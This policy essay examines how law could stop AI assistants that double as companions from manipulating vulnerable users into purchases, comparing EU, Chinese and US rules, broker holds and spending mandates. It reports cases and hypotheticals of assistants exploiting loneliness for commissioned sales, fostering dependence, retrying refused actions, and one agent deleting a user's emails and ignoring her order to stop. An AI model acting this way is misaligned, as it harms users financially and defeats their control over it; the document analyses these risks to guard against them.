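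However, this branch of law developed from cases involving exploding bottles and faulty brakes, and it generally compensates people for injury or damaged property, not for spending too much on a holiday. Its defenders can reply that the worst cases involve physical harm. Thongbue Wongbandue's family, for instance, could have based a claim on his death, though they would still have had to link the chatbot's design to his fall. Legislatures could also extend liability to financial loss, but they would need to define a defective suggestion, and they would probably borrow that definition from undue influence.

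### "Socio-digital" vulnerability

DiPaola and Calo begin by criticizing the law's tendency to protect people based on whether they belong to a category, such as children or people with a disability. In their example, an ordinary man who has been through a trauma and started drinking may be easy to exploit for months, but no special protection applies to him. Protecting one category can also hurt people outside it, as Replika's adult users found in 2023.

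They propose "socio-digital vulnerability", a susceptibility to interference that digital surroundings can create as well as exploit. They divide it into three kinds. Decisional vulnerability affects what people choose. Social vulnerability arises because people respond to machines that imitate companionship. Constitutive vulnerability, which they admit is more speculative, affects who a person becomes. Their example combining the first two is a companion app that encourages flirting and then offers paid erotic chat late at night, when users are most susceptible. Another example, from the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, is a robot vacuum cleaner that looks sad until its owner buys a software upgrade.

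The idea fits the accountant with the cookery weekend better than any of the court tests do. She isn't old, ill or confused, and the assistant has created most of her vulnerability. DiPaola and Calo are also interested in "power rules", the legal scholar Samuel Bray's term for rules that limit someone's power to do harm instead of waiting to punish its abuse. Under such a rule, nobody would need to establish what she was thinking.

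If everyone is vulnerable sometimes, a provider can't know when to be careful. It could try to detect loneliness or grief, but it would have to watch its users even more closely, and it would then have the information that a dishonest company would want.

In *Etridge*, one of the bank cases, the judges knew that most wives who guarantee a husband's debts are not under pressure, and that a bank can't tell which ones are. They also thought that many wives would be outraged if a bank asked. So they chose a trigger that anyone could see from the paperwork, and required the same modest step every time. A similar trigger for an assistant might be a payment above a certain size that the user hadn't asked about. The provider then wouldn't have to decide whether the widow was lonely that night or make her admit it.

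## Rules in China, the European Union and the United States

A claim for undue influence can undo a purchase only after it has happened, one customer at a time. Legislators have tried to act earlier, with rules that a provider must follow for all its users. Five sets of rules matter most here:

- The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, from 2005, covers almost everything a business does to sell to consumers.
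- Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulative AI since February 2025.
- New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025.
- California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026.
- China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026.

None of these rules was written for an assistant that both comforts a person and shops for her. Whether they help the widow depends on whether they apply to her assistant and to the cruise, who has to prove what, and how much the provider stands to lose.

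### When a general assistant counts as a companion

China's draft measures, published in December 2025, covered AI that imitates people and interacts with them emotionally. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that this could mean either only companion apps or virtually every chatbot. The final version is narrower. It applies to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026).

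The measures exempt work assistants, customer service and educational tools only if they don't involve that kind of interaction. The exemption therefore depends on how the assistant and its users interact, whatever the provider calls the product. Han Kun Law Offices (2026), a Chinese firm, treats continuity as the deciding factor, so a single chat with a customer service bot is exempt and long-term companionship is not. This test doesn't settle whether an assistant is exempt if most people use it for errands but a few confide in it every night. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the measures' definitions in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* and recommend combining a general description with a list of examples.

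Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reported in early July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike characters in their general assistants. Both companies call these characters "agents", but they were mostly user-designed tutors, role-playing figures and companions, not programs that make purchases. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) adds that Tencent had withdrawn a similar feature in June.

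ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, directed its users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). If the companion app can't spend money and the assistant has no personality, much of the danger of combining companionship with the power to spend disappears. The solution is crude, because some users lost companions they loved and a lonely person can still confide in an assistant without a personality.

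California defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, productivity and similar purposes. Muse has a memory and a friendly character, and people can talk to it about anything, so Meta would struggle to show that they use it only for productivity.

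New York's law is easier to avoid than California's. It covers systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier sessions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. But it exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI launched Dots mainly for work, so it could argue that a dot is exempt in New York even if it counts as a companion chatbot in California.

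JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, finds no meaningful policy difference between "AI companions" and general chatbots that people use for company, because the risks come from the same language models and design features. It cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 14% of American adults said they used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. The argument is strong for rules about conversation, but for rules about purchases it may be more useful to distinguish systems that can spend money from those that can't.

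Under the two European laws, nobody has to decide whether the widow's assistant is a companion, because Article 5 applies to any AI system and the Directive applies to any business selling to consumers.

### The European ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is the nearest thing in European law to a general ban on manipulation by AI. An authority that wanted to use it against the widow's provider would have to establish four things:

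1. The system used a subliminal technique, or one that was purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. The technique was meant to distort her behaviour materially, or had that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. She therefore made a decision she would not otherwise have made.
4. The result caused significant harm to her, to another person or to a group, or was reasonably likely to.

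Suppose the system had learned to propose trips late at night because lonely people accept them more often. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind courts, a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody at the company planned it, because a system can learn such techniques from its training data or from the way developers reward it. The second element covers effects as well as aims. So the provider couldn't defend itself just by showing that no employee chose to propose trips at 11 p.m.

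The third element is harder to prove because the authority would need to show that she wouldn't have booked the cruise anyway, and one customer's records are rarely enough. A comparison across thousands of customers might be enough if those who received the suggestion at night bought far more often than similar customers who received it in the morning. The provider probably already has the data and could run that comparison in an afternoon.

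Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Like Article 5(1)(a), it applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes significant harm, but it doesn't require a manipulative technique. The widow qualifies as vulnerable because she is 78 and has memory loss, but the accountant who agreed to the cookery weekend probably doesn't. The guidelines don't count loneliness as a specific social or economic situation because anyone may experience it, though they leave open that exploiting it could breach Article 5(1)(a). Recently divorced or bereaved people therefore have weaker protection when they most need it.

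### How much harm is significant

Most cases about purchases would probably fail on the last element, significant harm. The Act's introductory text expressly mentions serious effects on psychological health and financial interests, and it includes harm that builds up over time. A report that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, published with a law clinic at the French university Sciences Po nevertheless calls the requirement a major limit on Article 5, because it often excludes psychological harm. That goes too far as a reading of the law, but it may well prove right about enforcement, since dependence is difficult to measure and a company can always point to users who say they are happy.

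Her spending is easier to measure. As with undue influence, one $2,400 cruise would rarely be enough unless she is poor, but a year of such purchases might be.

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to a group of persons, but the harm in Article 5(1)(b) must fall on the user or another person. If 10,000 customers each bought an unwanted cruise, they would have spent $24 million between them. An authority could argue that this is significant harm to a group under Article 5(1)(a), even if no individual was seriously harmed. It would probably have to find seriously harmed individuals to apply Article 5(1)(b).

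The reference to "another person" could also help the people who receive messages. If an assistant manipulated the widow into cutting off her sister, the sister's suffering would count as well as the widow's. The other laws barely mention anyone except the user.

The Act's introductory text says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, aren't in themselves harmful manipulation. A provider would naturally describe a cruise suggestion as one of these practices.

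### What an older consumer law can do

Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is broadly unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision about a purchase that she wouldn't otherwise make. The directive doesn't require significant harm. If a business could foresee that its practice would particularly affect people who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the practice is judged by its likely effect on the average member of that group.

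The Directive also prohibits hiding the commercial purpose of a practice when it isn't clear from the context. The widow's assistant brings up the cruise while talking with her as a confidant, and doesn't mention the commission. That looks like a fairly ordinary breach, which could be identified without analysing her emotions.

A separate part of the Directive, on aggressive practices, defines undue influence as using a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. A court must also consider whether the business knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. This part fits the accountant's case better than Article 5(1)(b), because a divorce may be such a misfortune. But she would still have to show pressure, and an assistant applies very little pressure by saying it was looking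 forward to the trip.

BEUC says in its report that the Directive "lacks force" online because its paradigm is outdated. The criticism has some merit. The average consumer is a sensible standard for judging a poster that everybody sees, but a poor one for judging a message written for one woman using what she has confided over a year. National authorities also enforce the Directive separately, while the largest assistants operate across Europe. Even so, the Directive as written covers the widow's purchase more easily than the AI Act does. Its main weakness seems to be detection, because an authority first has to learn about a private conversation in which the customer noticed nothing wrong.

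For the report, the clinic tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI by posing as vulnerable users. Replika had strong guardrails but fostered dependence. Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content without protections, and My AI restricted some features for young people but still raised concerns. The tests are evidence of what the apps do in conversation, but they don't establish whether an assistant with access to a payment card would use that dependence to make sales.

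BEUC wants the planned Digital Fairness Act to ban addictive features and exploitative personalisation. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so consumers can't rely on the law yet.

### China's ban on emotional manipulation

The Chinese measures come closest to addressing the problem directly. Article 8 prohibits providers from using "emotional manipulation" and similar means to induce users to make unreasonable decisions. The December draft referred to "emotional traps", and some commentary still uses that phrase. Han Kun reads the ban as covering improper steering of spending and investment advice, which would include the cruise.

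Translators disagree on whether a breach requires harm as well as an unreasonable decision. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) refers to unreasonable decisions that harm the user's lawful interests, and City-Yuwa's Japanese version also requires both. The World Internet Conference (2026) presents them as alternatives, so inducing an irrational decision would be enough. If the first reading is right, a provider that manipulated the widow into buying a pleasant cruise at a fair price has probably done nothing unlawful. The result would be similar under California's law on elder abuse.

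The measures don't define an unreasonable decision either. It seems clearly unreasonable for a woman who is afraid of the sea to buy a cruise, but people are entitled to spend money foolishly. An official who decides which purchases are unreasonable may judge the buyer's taste instead of the provider's conduct.

More unusually, Article 13 requires a provider that discovers a user is clearly facing or has suffered a major loss of property to step in to help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The drafters presumably had fraud by outsiders in mind, but the duty would also cover the assistant's own sales. If the assistant had sold a widow $30,000 of holidays and her sister was her emergency contact, the provider would have to contact the sister about those sales. The article does not specify how large a loss must be to count as "major".

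China has a separate document on payments, bookings and messages by AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates policy opinions that three government bodies issued in May. They call for a clear division between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need her authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone. The user keeps the right to know what the agent does and the final say over it. The opinions also warn about emotional dependence among children and older people, and encourage the industry to use credit ratings against companies that induce people to spend.

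Of these texts, only this one discusses emotional dependence and authority to act together. But it sets out policy for regulators and industry to develop, and favours self-assessment and self-regulation for everyday uses, probably including holiday bookings. The binding measures deal with feelings, while the document that deals with actions is mostly guidance. Latham & Watkins thinks the binding measures are unlikely to apply to providers outside China.

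### What American law leaves out

California's companion law and New York's mainly require providers to tell users that they are talking to software and to respond when someone expresses suicidal thoughts. California's also adds protections for minors. Neither law bans manipulating an adult or mentions purchases, bookings or messages, so the widow's provider could comply with both even if its assistant proposed the cruise at 11 p.m. because she was lonely.

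*Are We Still Rational Actors?* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces the American debate to lawsuits over the suicides of teenagers. Those cases prompted the laws, so legislators began with crisis protocols.

Newer state laws have mostly covered the same subjects. JCOTS counts almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026, and 16 states had passed legislation by the end of July. Ten of the bills that passed contain provisions for minors, partly because a White House executive order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but makes an exception for child safety. Several states therefore focused on children, and that focus does little for elderly users.

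The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, could go further, because the law it enforces bans unfair or deceptive practices by almost any business, and a hidden commission might count as one. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers and how they make money from engagement. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they are not accusations of lawbreaking. The question about money is the most promising for adults, since the answers could show whether a provider earns more when a lonely user keeps using the chatbot or spends money.

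In Congress, the best-known bill is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. As introduced, it would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. JCOTS still described the federal measures as proposals in August 2026.

### Older users, dependence and the right to leave

China's measures do much more about attachment itself. They prohibit excessive flattery that makes users dependent in ways that damage their real relationships. Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, providers must use a pop-up or similar notice to remind them that the replies come from an AI. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human. California's three-hour reminder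 applies only to users the operator knows are minors.

Article 19 addresses the tactics that companion apps use when people say goodbye. A provider must offer an easy way to leave, and if a user asks to leave by voice, keyword or button, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct her by continuing the conversation. An app that answers a goodbye with "Leaving already?" and hints at a secret would seem to break Chinese law. Article 19 wouldn't cover an assistant that acts hurt when a user declines a purchase, because the accountant who turns down the cookery weekend isn't trying to leave. Article 8 might cover it if she gave in and bought the weekend.

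Wang Zhechen, a psychologist quoted in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), thinks children and older adults become attached more easily because AI is always available, patient and compliant. The measures prohibit virtual partners and relatives for minors. For older users, they require providers to give guidance on healthy use, display risk warnings prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. The draft also banned companions that imitate an older user's relatives, but the final text drops that ban and encourages companionship services for the elderly.

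I would count that as an improvement on balance if it weren't for how little remains. <br>

Respecting an older person's choice of company is right, but a risk warning does little for someone with memory loss.

Dong and Wang object that the measures classify vulnerable people by a single standard, and they would add mental condition. This would cover grieving and depressed people whom age limits miss, but providers would have to monitor their users more closely to identify them. Xin Yanyan, interviewed in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), says regulators will have to keep working out in practice how to balance users' autonomy with necessary protection.

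The measures also require advance notice before a service closes, where possible, and give users the right to copy their chat histories. Users had little warning of the shutdowns that preceded the measures. Doubao gave 12 days' notice and Qwen gave some users six, both less than the 15 days OpenAI allowed before GPT-4o's final withdrawal.

### Proof and penalties

| Rule | Who can bring a case | What they must show | Main consequences |
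|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures | Regulators | A breach of the measures | Orders to correct or suspend the service; fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if the breach harms life or health |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Public authorities | Manipulation or exploitation, distorted behaviour and significant harm | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Authorities, consumer groups and affected consumers, under national law | An unfair practice likely to change a purchasing decision | National fines; compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract |
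| California's SB 243 | An injured user | A breach that caused an actual injury | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
| New York's companion law | The state attorney general | A breach of the notice or crisis rules | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day |

The usual maximum fine in China is only 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), which a provider earning $240 per cruise would recover after 63 sales. An order to stop offering the service is a much greater threat, and the largest companies withdrew their characters quickly, which suggests that they take it seriously. Other Chinese laws, such as the one on personal information, may bring heavier penalties. But the measures give the widow no claim of her own and no way to recover her $2,400.

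A company that breaches Article 5 of the EU's AI Act can be fined up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but an authority must first prove every element of the breach. The best-known European penalty against a companion app so far came under data protection law. Italy fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025 because it had no proper legal basis for processing people's data and checked their ages poorly. An authority can find those failings in a company's documents, but it has to reconstruct manipulation from conversations.

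California makes it easiest for individuals to sue, since damages of $1,000 per violation make a small claim worth bringing. But the widow would have no claim under SB 243, because she knows her assistant is software and the law doesn't prohibit the suggestion that led to her loss.

None of these laws shifts the burden of proof to the provider, as English courts can in cases of undue influence. BEUC recommends new liability rules that would make it easier for victims to prove their claims. Even if private claims improve, there is still good reason to have public enforcement, because a regulator can demand records that a customer will never see.

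### What disclosure can and can't do

Legislators have good reasons to favor disclosure rules. The rules cost little, regulators can check compliance by opening the app, and adults remain free to keep whatever companion they like. Disclosure can also matter a great deal to someone as confused as Thongbue Wongbandue was about the chatbot Big sis Billie.

The California and New York rules might not have helped Wongbandue, though. California requires a notice only where a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. A court might find that a reasonable person would have noticed the "AI" label on Billie's profile, even though Wongbandue's mind was no longer reliable. New York requires a notice at the start of an interaction, but not more than once a day. Billie's chat already began with a notice, which didn't help, and the conversation was so short that a reminder every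 three hours might never have appeared.

The evidence is discouraging for users who already know they are talking to software. The American companion laws require the kind of notice that had no effect in the experiment on political persuasion, where only quoting the chatbot's instructions helped. Of the five sets of rules, only the European Directive clearly requires a business to disclose its commercial purpose, and it doesn't require the business to disclose its instructions to the assistant.

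Xin and colleagues give a further reason for doubt, arguing that the risk from a companion accumulates over a relationship, so a single disclosure can't deal with it. They would add "protective friction" and designs that let people correct mistakes. *价值嵌入与程序防御*, an earlier comparison by one of them (辛, 2026), connects the choice of rules to a view of the user. In this account, American law assumes that people can decide for themselves how close to get to a machine and intervenes mainly to prevent extremes such as suicide, while China's approach starts from people's vulnerability. The contrast describes the companion laws well, but it oversimplifies American law a little, since American courts have for generations set aside bargains made by vulnerable people.

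### Objections from companies and on grounds of free speech

Some companies have warned that rigid rules will impede innovation, a self-interested complaint that is partly fair. The Chinese draft would have required a human to take over conversations about suicide, which a small provider with a million users could hardly have staffed. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) explains that the final version replaced this requirement with a weaker duty to intervene and contact someone, and describes the dropped requirements as difficult to implement at scale.

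Other concessions are harder to defend. An earlier version of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use. The legislature removed this restriction, although it was the part of the bill that came closest to addressing manipulation. Xin and colleagues describe the bargaining over both state laws as "subtractive revision".

The free-speech objection is stronger. A companion consists almost entirely of words, and an adult who wants a jealous or needy character is choosing a kind of fiction. To enforce a ban on emotional manipulation, officials must decide which lines are manipulative and which are merely moving. The worry has a basis in China, where the article that prohibits emotional manipulation also prohibits content that goes against "socialist core values", and the same regulators enforce both.

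In the United States, the free-speech objection has had a mixed reception so far. Han Kun describes an early ruling in the case against Character.AI, in which a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that a chatbot's output is automatically protected speech and allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed. The parties settled, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning. JCOTS advises legislators to target design features instead of content. This should leave laws less open to a free-speech challenge, although a chatbot's warmth is arguably both design and content.

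The objection is much weaker once an assistant can act, because charging a payment card or reserving a cabin isn't speech in any ordinary sense. A legislature could regulate how soon after the widow's late-night conversation the assistant may spend her money, without restricting anything said in that conversation.

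## Limits on purchases, bookings and messages for vulnerable users

Professionals who handle other people's money already work under limits that an AI assistant could adopt. Suppose an 80-year-old client asks her American stockbroker to send most of her savings to a man she met online. She has the right to give her money away, and brokers used to worry that refusing would break industry rules and that phoning her daughter would breach her privacy.

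### What a broker may do

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, has two rules for this situation.

FINRA's *4512. Customer Account Information* requires a firm to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact, an adult it may contact about the customer's account. The firm must tell the customer in writing what it may discuss with that person, such as possible exploitation, the customer's health, or who holds legal authority to act for the customer. The customer can open the account without naming anyone, and a trusted contact gets no power over the customer's money.

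FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* lets a brokerage firm delay a payment or a trade. It covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults if the firm reasonably believes that an impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. To place a hold, the firm must also reasonably believe that someone has exploited the customer financially or will try to. Exploitation includes getting control of the customer's money through "deception, intimidation or undue influence", so the firm doesn't need evidence of forgery.

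A hold then runs to a timetable, counted in business days:

- **At once:** the firm starts an internal review. A supervisor, compliance officer or lawyer must authorise the hold, not the client's own broker.
- **Within 2 days:** the firm tells the customer, anyone else authorised on the account and the trusted contact, but it can leave out a person it suspects.
- **After 15 days:** the hold ends unless the review supports the suspicion.
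- **After 25 days:** it ends unless the firm has also reported the matter to a state authority or a court.
- **After 55 days:** it ends unless an authority or court extends it.

The hold applies to the suspicious payment, not to the whole account, so the client's mortgage payment still goes out. FINRA has warned that it would discipline a firm that used a hold to stop a customer moving her money to a competitor. Firms don't have to use the rule, but it protects those that do from discipline under certain other FINRA rules.

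### Whether holds work

FINRA's 2020 review of the rule describes a hold that kept one investor from losing $200,000, about two thirds of the account, to a scam about a CIA lawsuit. Holds also kept another investor from losing $60,000 to a romance scam and a third from losing $50,000 to a brother-in-law. The regulator picked these cases, and they can't be used to estimate how often a hold stopped a payment that the customer had good reason to make. About 53% of the firms that had placed a hold had been unable to resolve a matter within the 25 days then allowed. One common reason was that the customer didn't believe anyone was exploiting her.

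Better evidence comes from state laws that gave brokers and investment advisers similar powers. Thirty states had adopted some version by 2020, at different times, so *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) could compare states before and after adoption. According to Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, reports of elder abuse from financial firms fell by 15% of their average level. Isolated older people benefited most, and cases involving cards, cheques and wire transfers fell significantly. Complaints against advisers didn't rise. An earlier draft, *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020), put the fall in suspected cases at only 4% to 6%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Reports may also have fallen because firms that can stop a payment themselves see less need to report it. But financial crimes against older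 people fell in FBI data too, which a change in firms' reporting would not easily explain.

The result for isolated people is encouraging for someone like the widow, but brokers have more reason to use holds than assistant providers do. A broker usually loses business when money leaves an account, so a hold suits the firm as well as the client. A provider that earns a commission loses $240 if the widow's cruise falls through. The provider would also have to suspect its own product, while a broker is looking for an outsider. An optional rule could therefore work well for brokers and have almost no effect on assistants' purchases. A hold on those purchases would probably have to be compulsory, or controlled by a company with less to gain from the sale, such as the user's bank.

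### What a power of attorney leaves out

A power of attorney, a document in which one person authorises another to act for her, is the closest thing in older law to a standing permission. Under the uniform act that many American states have adopted, she can grant general authority in a sentence. But the person she appoints still can't give her money away, change the beneficiary of her pension, alter a trust or delegate his authority unless she expressly grants each of those powers.

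The law singles out these acts because they can do so much damage to her property and her plans for it after her death. Giving away her car, unlike selling it, brings her nothing in return, and a change of beneficiary may go unnoticed until after she dies. A general phrase she signed years ago is poor evidence that she wanted any of this. Even an express power to make gifts has a default limit per recipient, which she can raise or lower. Unless the document allows it, an agent who isn't her spouse, ancestor or descendant can't use his authority to give himself a share of her property.

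If the same limits applied to assistants, "handle my holidays" would let an assistant book the widow a hotel, but not pay for a friend's hotel or share her card with another company's agent. The commission on the cruise creates the same danger as a gift from her would, because the party using her authority profits from using it. A standing permission therefore shouldn't cover purchases that pay the assistant's provider unless she has expressly agreed to that.

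Assistants need a stricter rule for messages than human helpers do. A general power of attorney normally lets the holder read a widow's post and write letters for her, which is sensible when the holder is a daughter dealing with the gas company. An assistant with the same freedom could also reply to the widow's sister. People have regretted personal messages that Claude drafted, even when they sent the messages themselves, so an assistant should need explicit permission to write to family, and that permission should name the recipient.

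The law also protects a bank that refuses a power of attorney because it believes in good faith that the holder is abusing his position, provided somebody reports this to the authorities. A payment service could have a similar right to refuse an assistant's order without first proving that anyone had manipulated the user.

### Why asking each time isn't enough

Agents are fairly good at asking for confirmation before they act. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports tests of an agent the company released more than a year before Dots. The agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. Across all the actions that called for confirmation, it asked 91% of the time, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The agent did worse on tasks it was supposed to refuse outright, such as transferring money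 between accounts. It refused 89% of those, while one of its predecessors refused 98%.

At that launch, OpenAI also made the agent pause on sensitive websites, such as email or banking, if the user looked away, and switched off the agent's memory so that attackers couldn't extract what was in it. Dots draw on ChatGPT's memory and work while the user is away, so neither precaution applies to them in its original form.

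The tests measure only whether the agent asks, and the evidence on whether users read the question is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts in its programming agent. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that people fail to read them. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the routine prompts. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

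The testers were not risking their own work, and Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even if real users were three times as careful, most of them would still have approved the command.

People who don't write software aren't obviously better than developers at supervising agents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment in which 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The agent carried out 148 unrequested actions in that group, about 60% of the possible total, and participants had approved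 133 of them. This group blocked unrequested actions less often than people who were asked to approve each action.

Some participants may have liked the extras because the money and inbox weren't theirs. But the study already used neutral wording, so neutral wording isn't enough by itself. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts.

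More encouragingly, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the whole plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan often just means wanting changes, but the difference suggests that people do read a question when there is something to judge. An assistant should therefore ask less often. If it asks the widow about every bus ticket and carton of milk, she may approve the cruise without reading the question.

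*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when it can't. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, but it kept trying other ways to do the same thing. When a user declines a purchase, the assistant should drop it and not offer a cheaper alternative.

### A control for each kind of action

The harm an action can do depends mostly on how much it costs, whether the user can undo it, and whether it affects anyone else. All three can be identified from the transaction itself, like the trigger the judges chose in *Etridge*. The table gives one possible scheme, which treats anything over $500 as expensive. That figure and the time limits are only illustrations.

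| Kind of action | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, easy to undo | A $40 grocery order | Standing permission within a monthly cap, expiring after 90 days |
| Cheap but final | A $60 non-refundable ticket | Approval outside the chat |
| Expensive but refundable | A $900 hotel with free cancellation | Approval outside the chat, and a reminder before the refund deadline |
| Expensive and final | A $2,400 cruise | Approval outside the chat, an overnight hold and a second approval |
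| Routine message | Moving a dentist's appointment | Standing permission for that recipient and purpose |
| Personal message | A reply to a sister | The user reads the full text beside the latest messages before it goes |
| Gift, transfer or access for another agent | Paying a friend's rent | Express permission for that act, and a hold if it is expensive |
| Anything that pays the provider | A cruise with a 10% commission | No suggestion during an emotional conversation; the commission appears in the approval request |

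An action can fall into more than one row, in which case all the controls apply.

The spending cap has to be cumulative, or ten purchases of $240 would get round a limit that stops one of $2,400. Expiry dates end permissions that users gave in a cheerful week and then forgot. However, people with failing memories might not manage to renew their permissions and would then lose their grocery deliveries. Permissions for food, medicine and household bills could therefore renew automatically unless the user cancels, much as a broker's hold does not stop mortgage payments.

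"Outside the chat" means on a separate screen, preferably one that the bank or payment service controls, without the assistant's character or voice. The screen would show the item, the total, the refund terms, who suggested it and what the provider earns. The yes and no buttons would look the same. The assistant couldn't comment while the user decides or express disappointment afterwards. This wouldn't undo the effect of an hour's conversation, but it would prevent the assistant from adding pressure during the decision, and users would no longer have to refuse something they see as a friend directly. Nobody seems to have tested such a screen on people who are attached to their assistants.

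When the overnight hold ends, the assistant should ask the widow whether she still wants to make the purchase. If it went ahead unless she cancelled it, the hold would protect only people who remembered to cancel, and she might not. Fares can go up during the hold, so the assistant could take a free reservation where the seller offers one.

The ban on paid suggestions would apply when a user is talking about grief, fear, illness or loneliness, and would last until the next day so that the assistant couldn't just wait for a pause. If the user asked about cruises, the assistant could answer, but it would have to disclose any commission. The software would sometimes misjudge a conversation, but a ban applied by mistake would only delay a seller's offer by a day. The experiments on hidden sales instructions support this ban better than they would support a limit on friendliness, though they didn't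 test whether the time of day or the user's mood matters.

### Enforcing a cap outside the model

A cap is weak if it exists only as an instruction to the assistant. The study of permission policies describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

A signed payment mandate sets a spending cap that the model can't change. Suppose the widow allows purchases of up to $200 each and $500 a month, until 31 March. Her phone writes these terms into a short digital document, the mandate, and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the phone. The assistant gets the signed mandate but not the key. To buy something, it presents the mandate to the payment service, which checks the signature with a matching public key that can verify signatures but can't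 create them. If anyone has changed $200 to $2,400, the check fails.

For a purchase of *a* dollars, the service pays only if the signature is valid, the mandate hasn't expired, and

a ≤ 200 and S + a ≤ 500

where S is what the assistant has already spent that month. The service keeps its own count of S, so it doesn't rely on the assistant's arithmetic. The cruise fails at once, because 2,400 is more than 200. It makes no difference how persuasive the conversation was, or whether a malicious web page has hijacked the assistant.

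Limits on messages are harder to enforce from outside the agent than limits on spending, where a payment service only has to compare numbers. The same study describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and applies the user's rules before passing anything on. To do this, the program first uses an AI model to work out what each tool does. On 100 tools it hadn't seen before, many of them chosen to be difficult, its labels matched the human ones exactly 69% of the time, though it got the main action right in 90% of cases.

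A mandate controls only the payments that pass through it, not those made with a card that a shop has on file. The assistant could also talk the user into signing a mandate with a higher limit, so an increase should take effect a day later, while a decrease should apply immediately.

### Finding the vulnerable users, or protecting everyone

A provider might prefer to apply these delays only to vulnerable users, but it would then have to identify which users are vulnerable.

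Suppose it has a million users and 0.15% of them are at risk, which is OpenAI's estimate for signs of heightened attachment. Suppose also that its detector catches 90% of those people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. (Both rates are invented.)

- At risk: 1,500 people, of whom the detector flags 1,350 and misses 150.
- Not at risk: 998,500 people, of whom it flags 49,925.
- Flagged in all: 51,275 people, of whom 1,350, or about 2.6%, are at risk.

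So about 37 of every 38 flags would be mistakes, even though the detector sounds accurate. In general, if *p* is the share of users at risk, *s* the share of them it catches and *f* the share of other users it wrongly flags, the proportion of flags that are right is

ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, the second term in the brackets is much larger than the first. For at least half the flags to be right, the detector can wrongly flag at most about 0.135% of the other users.

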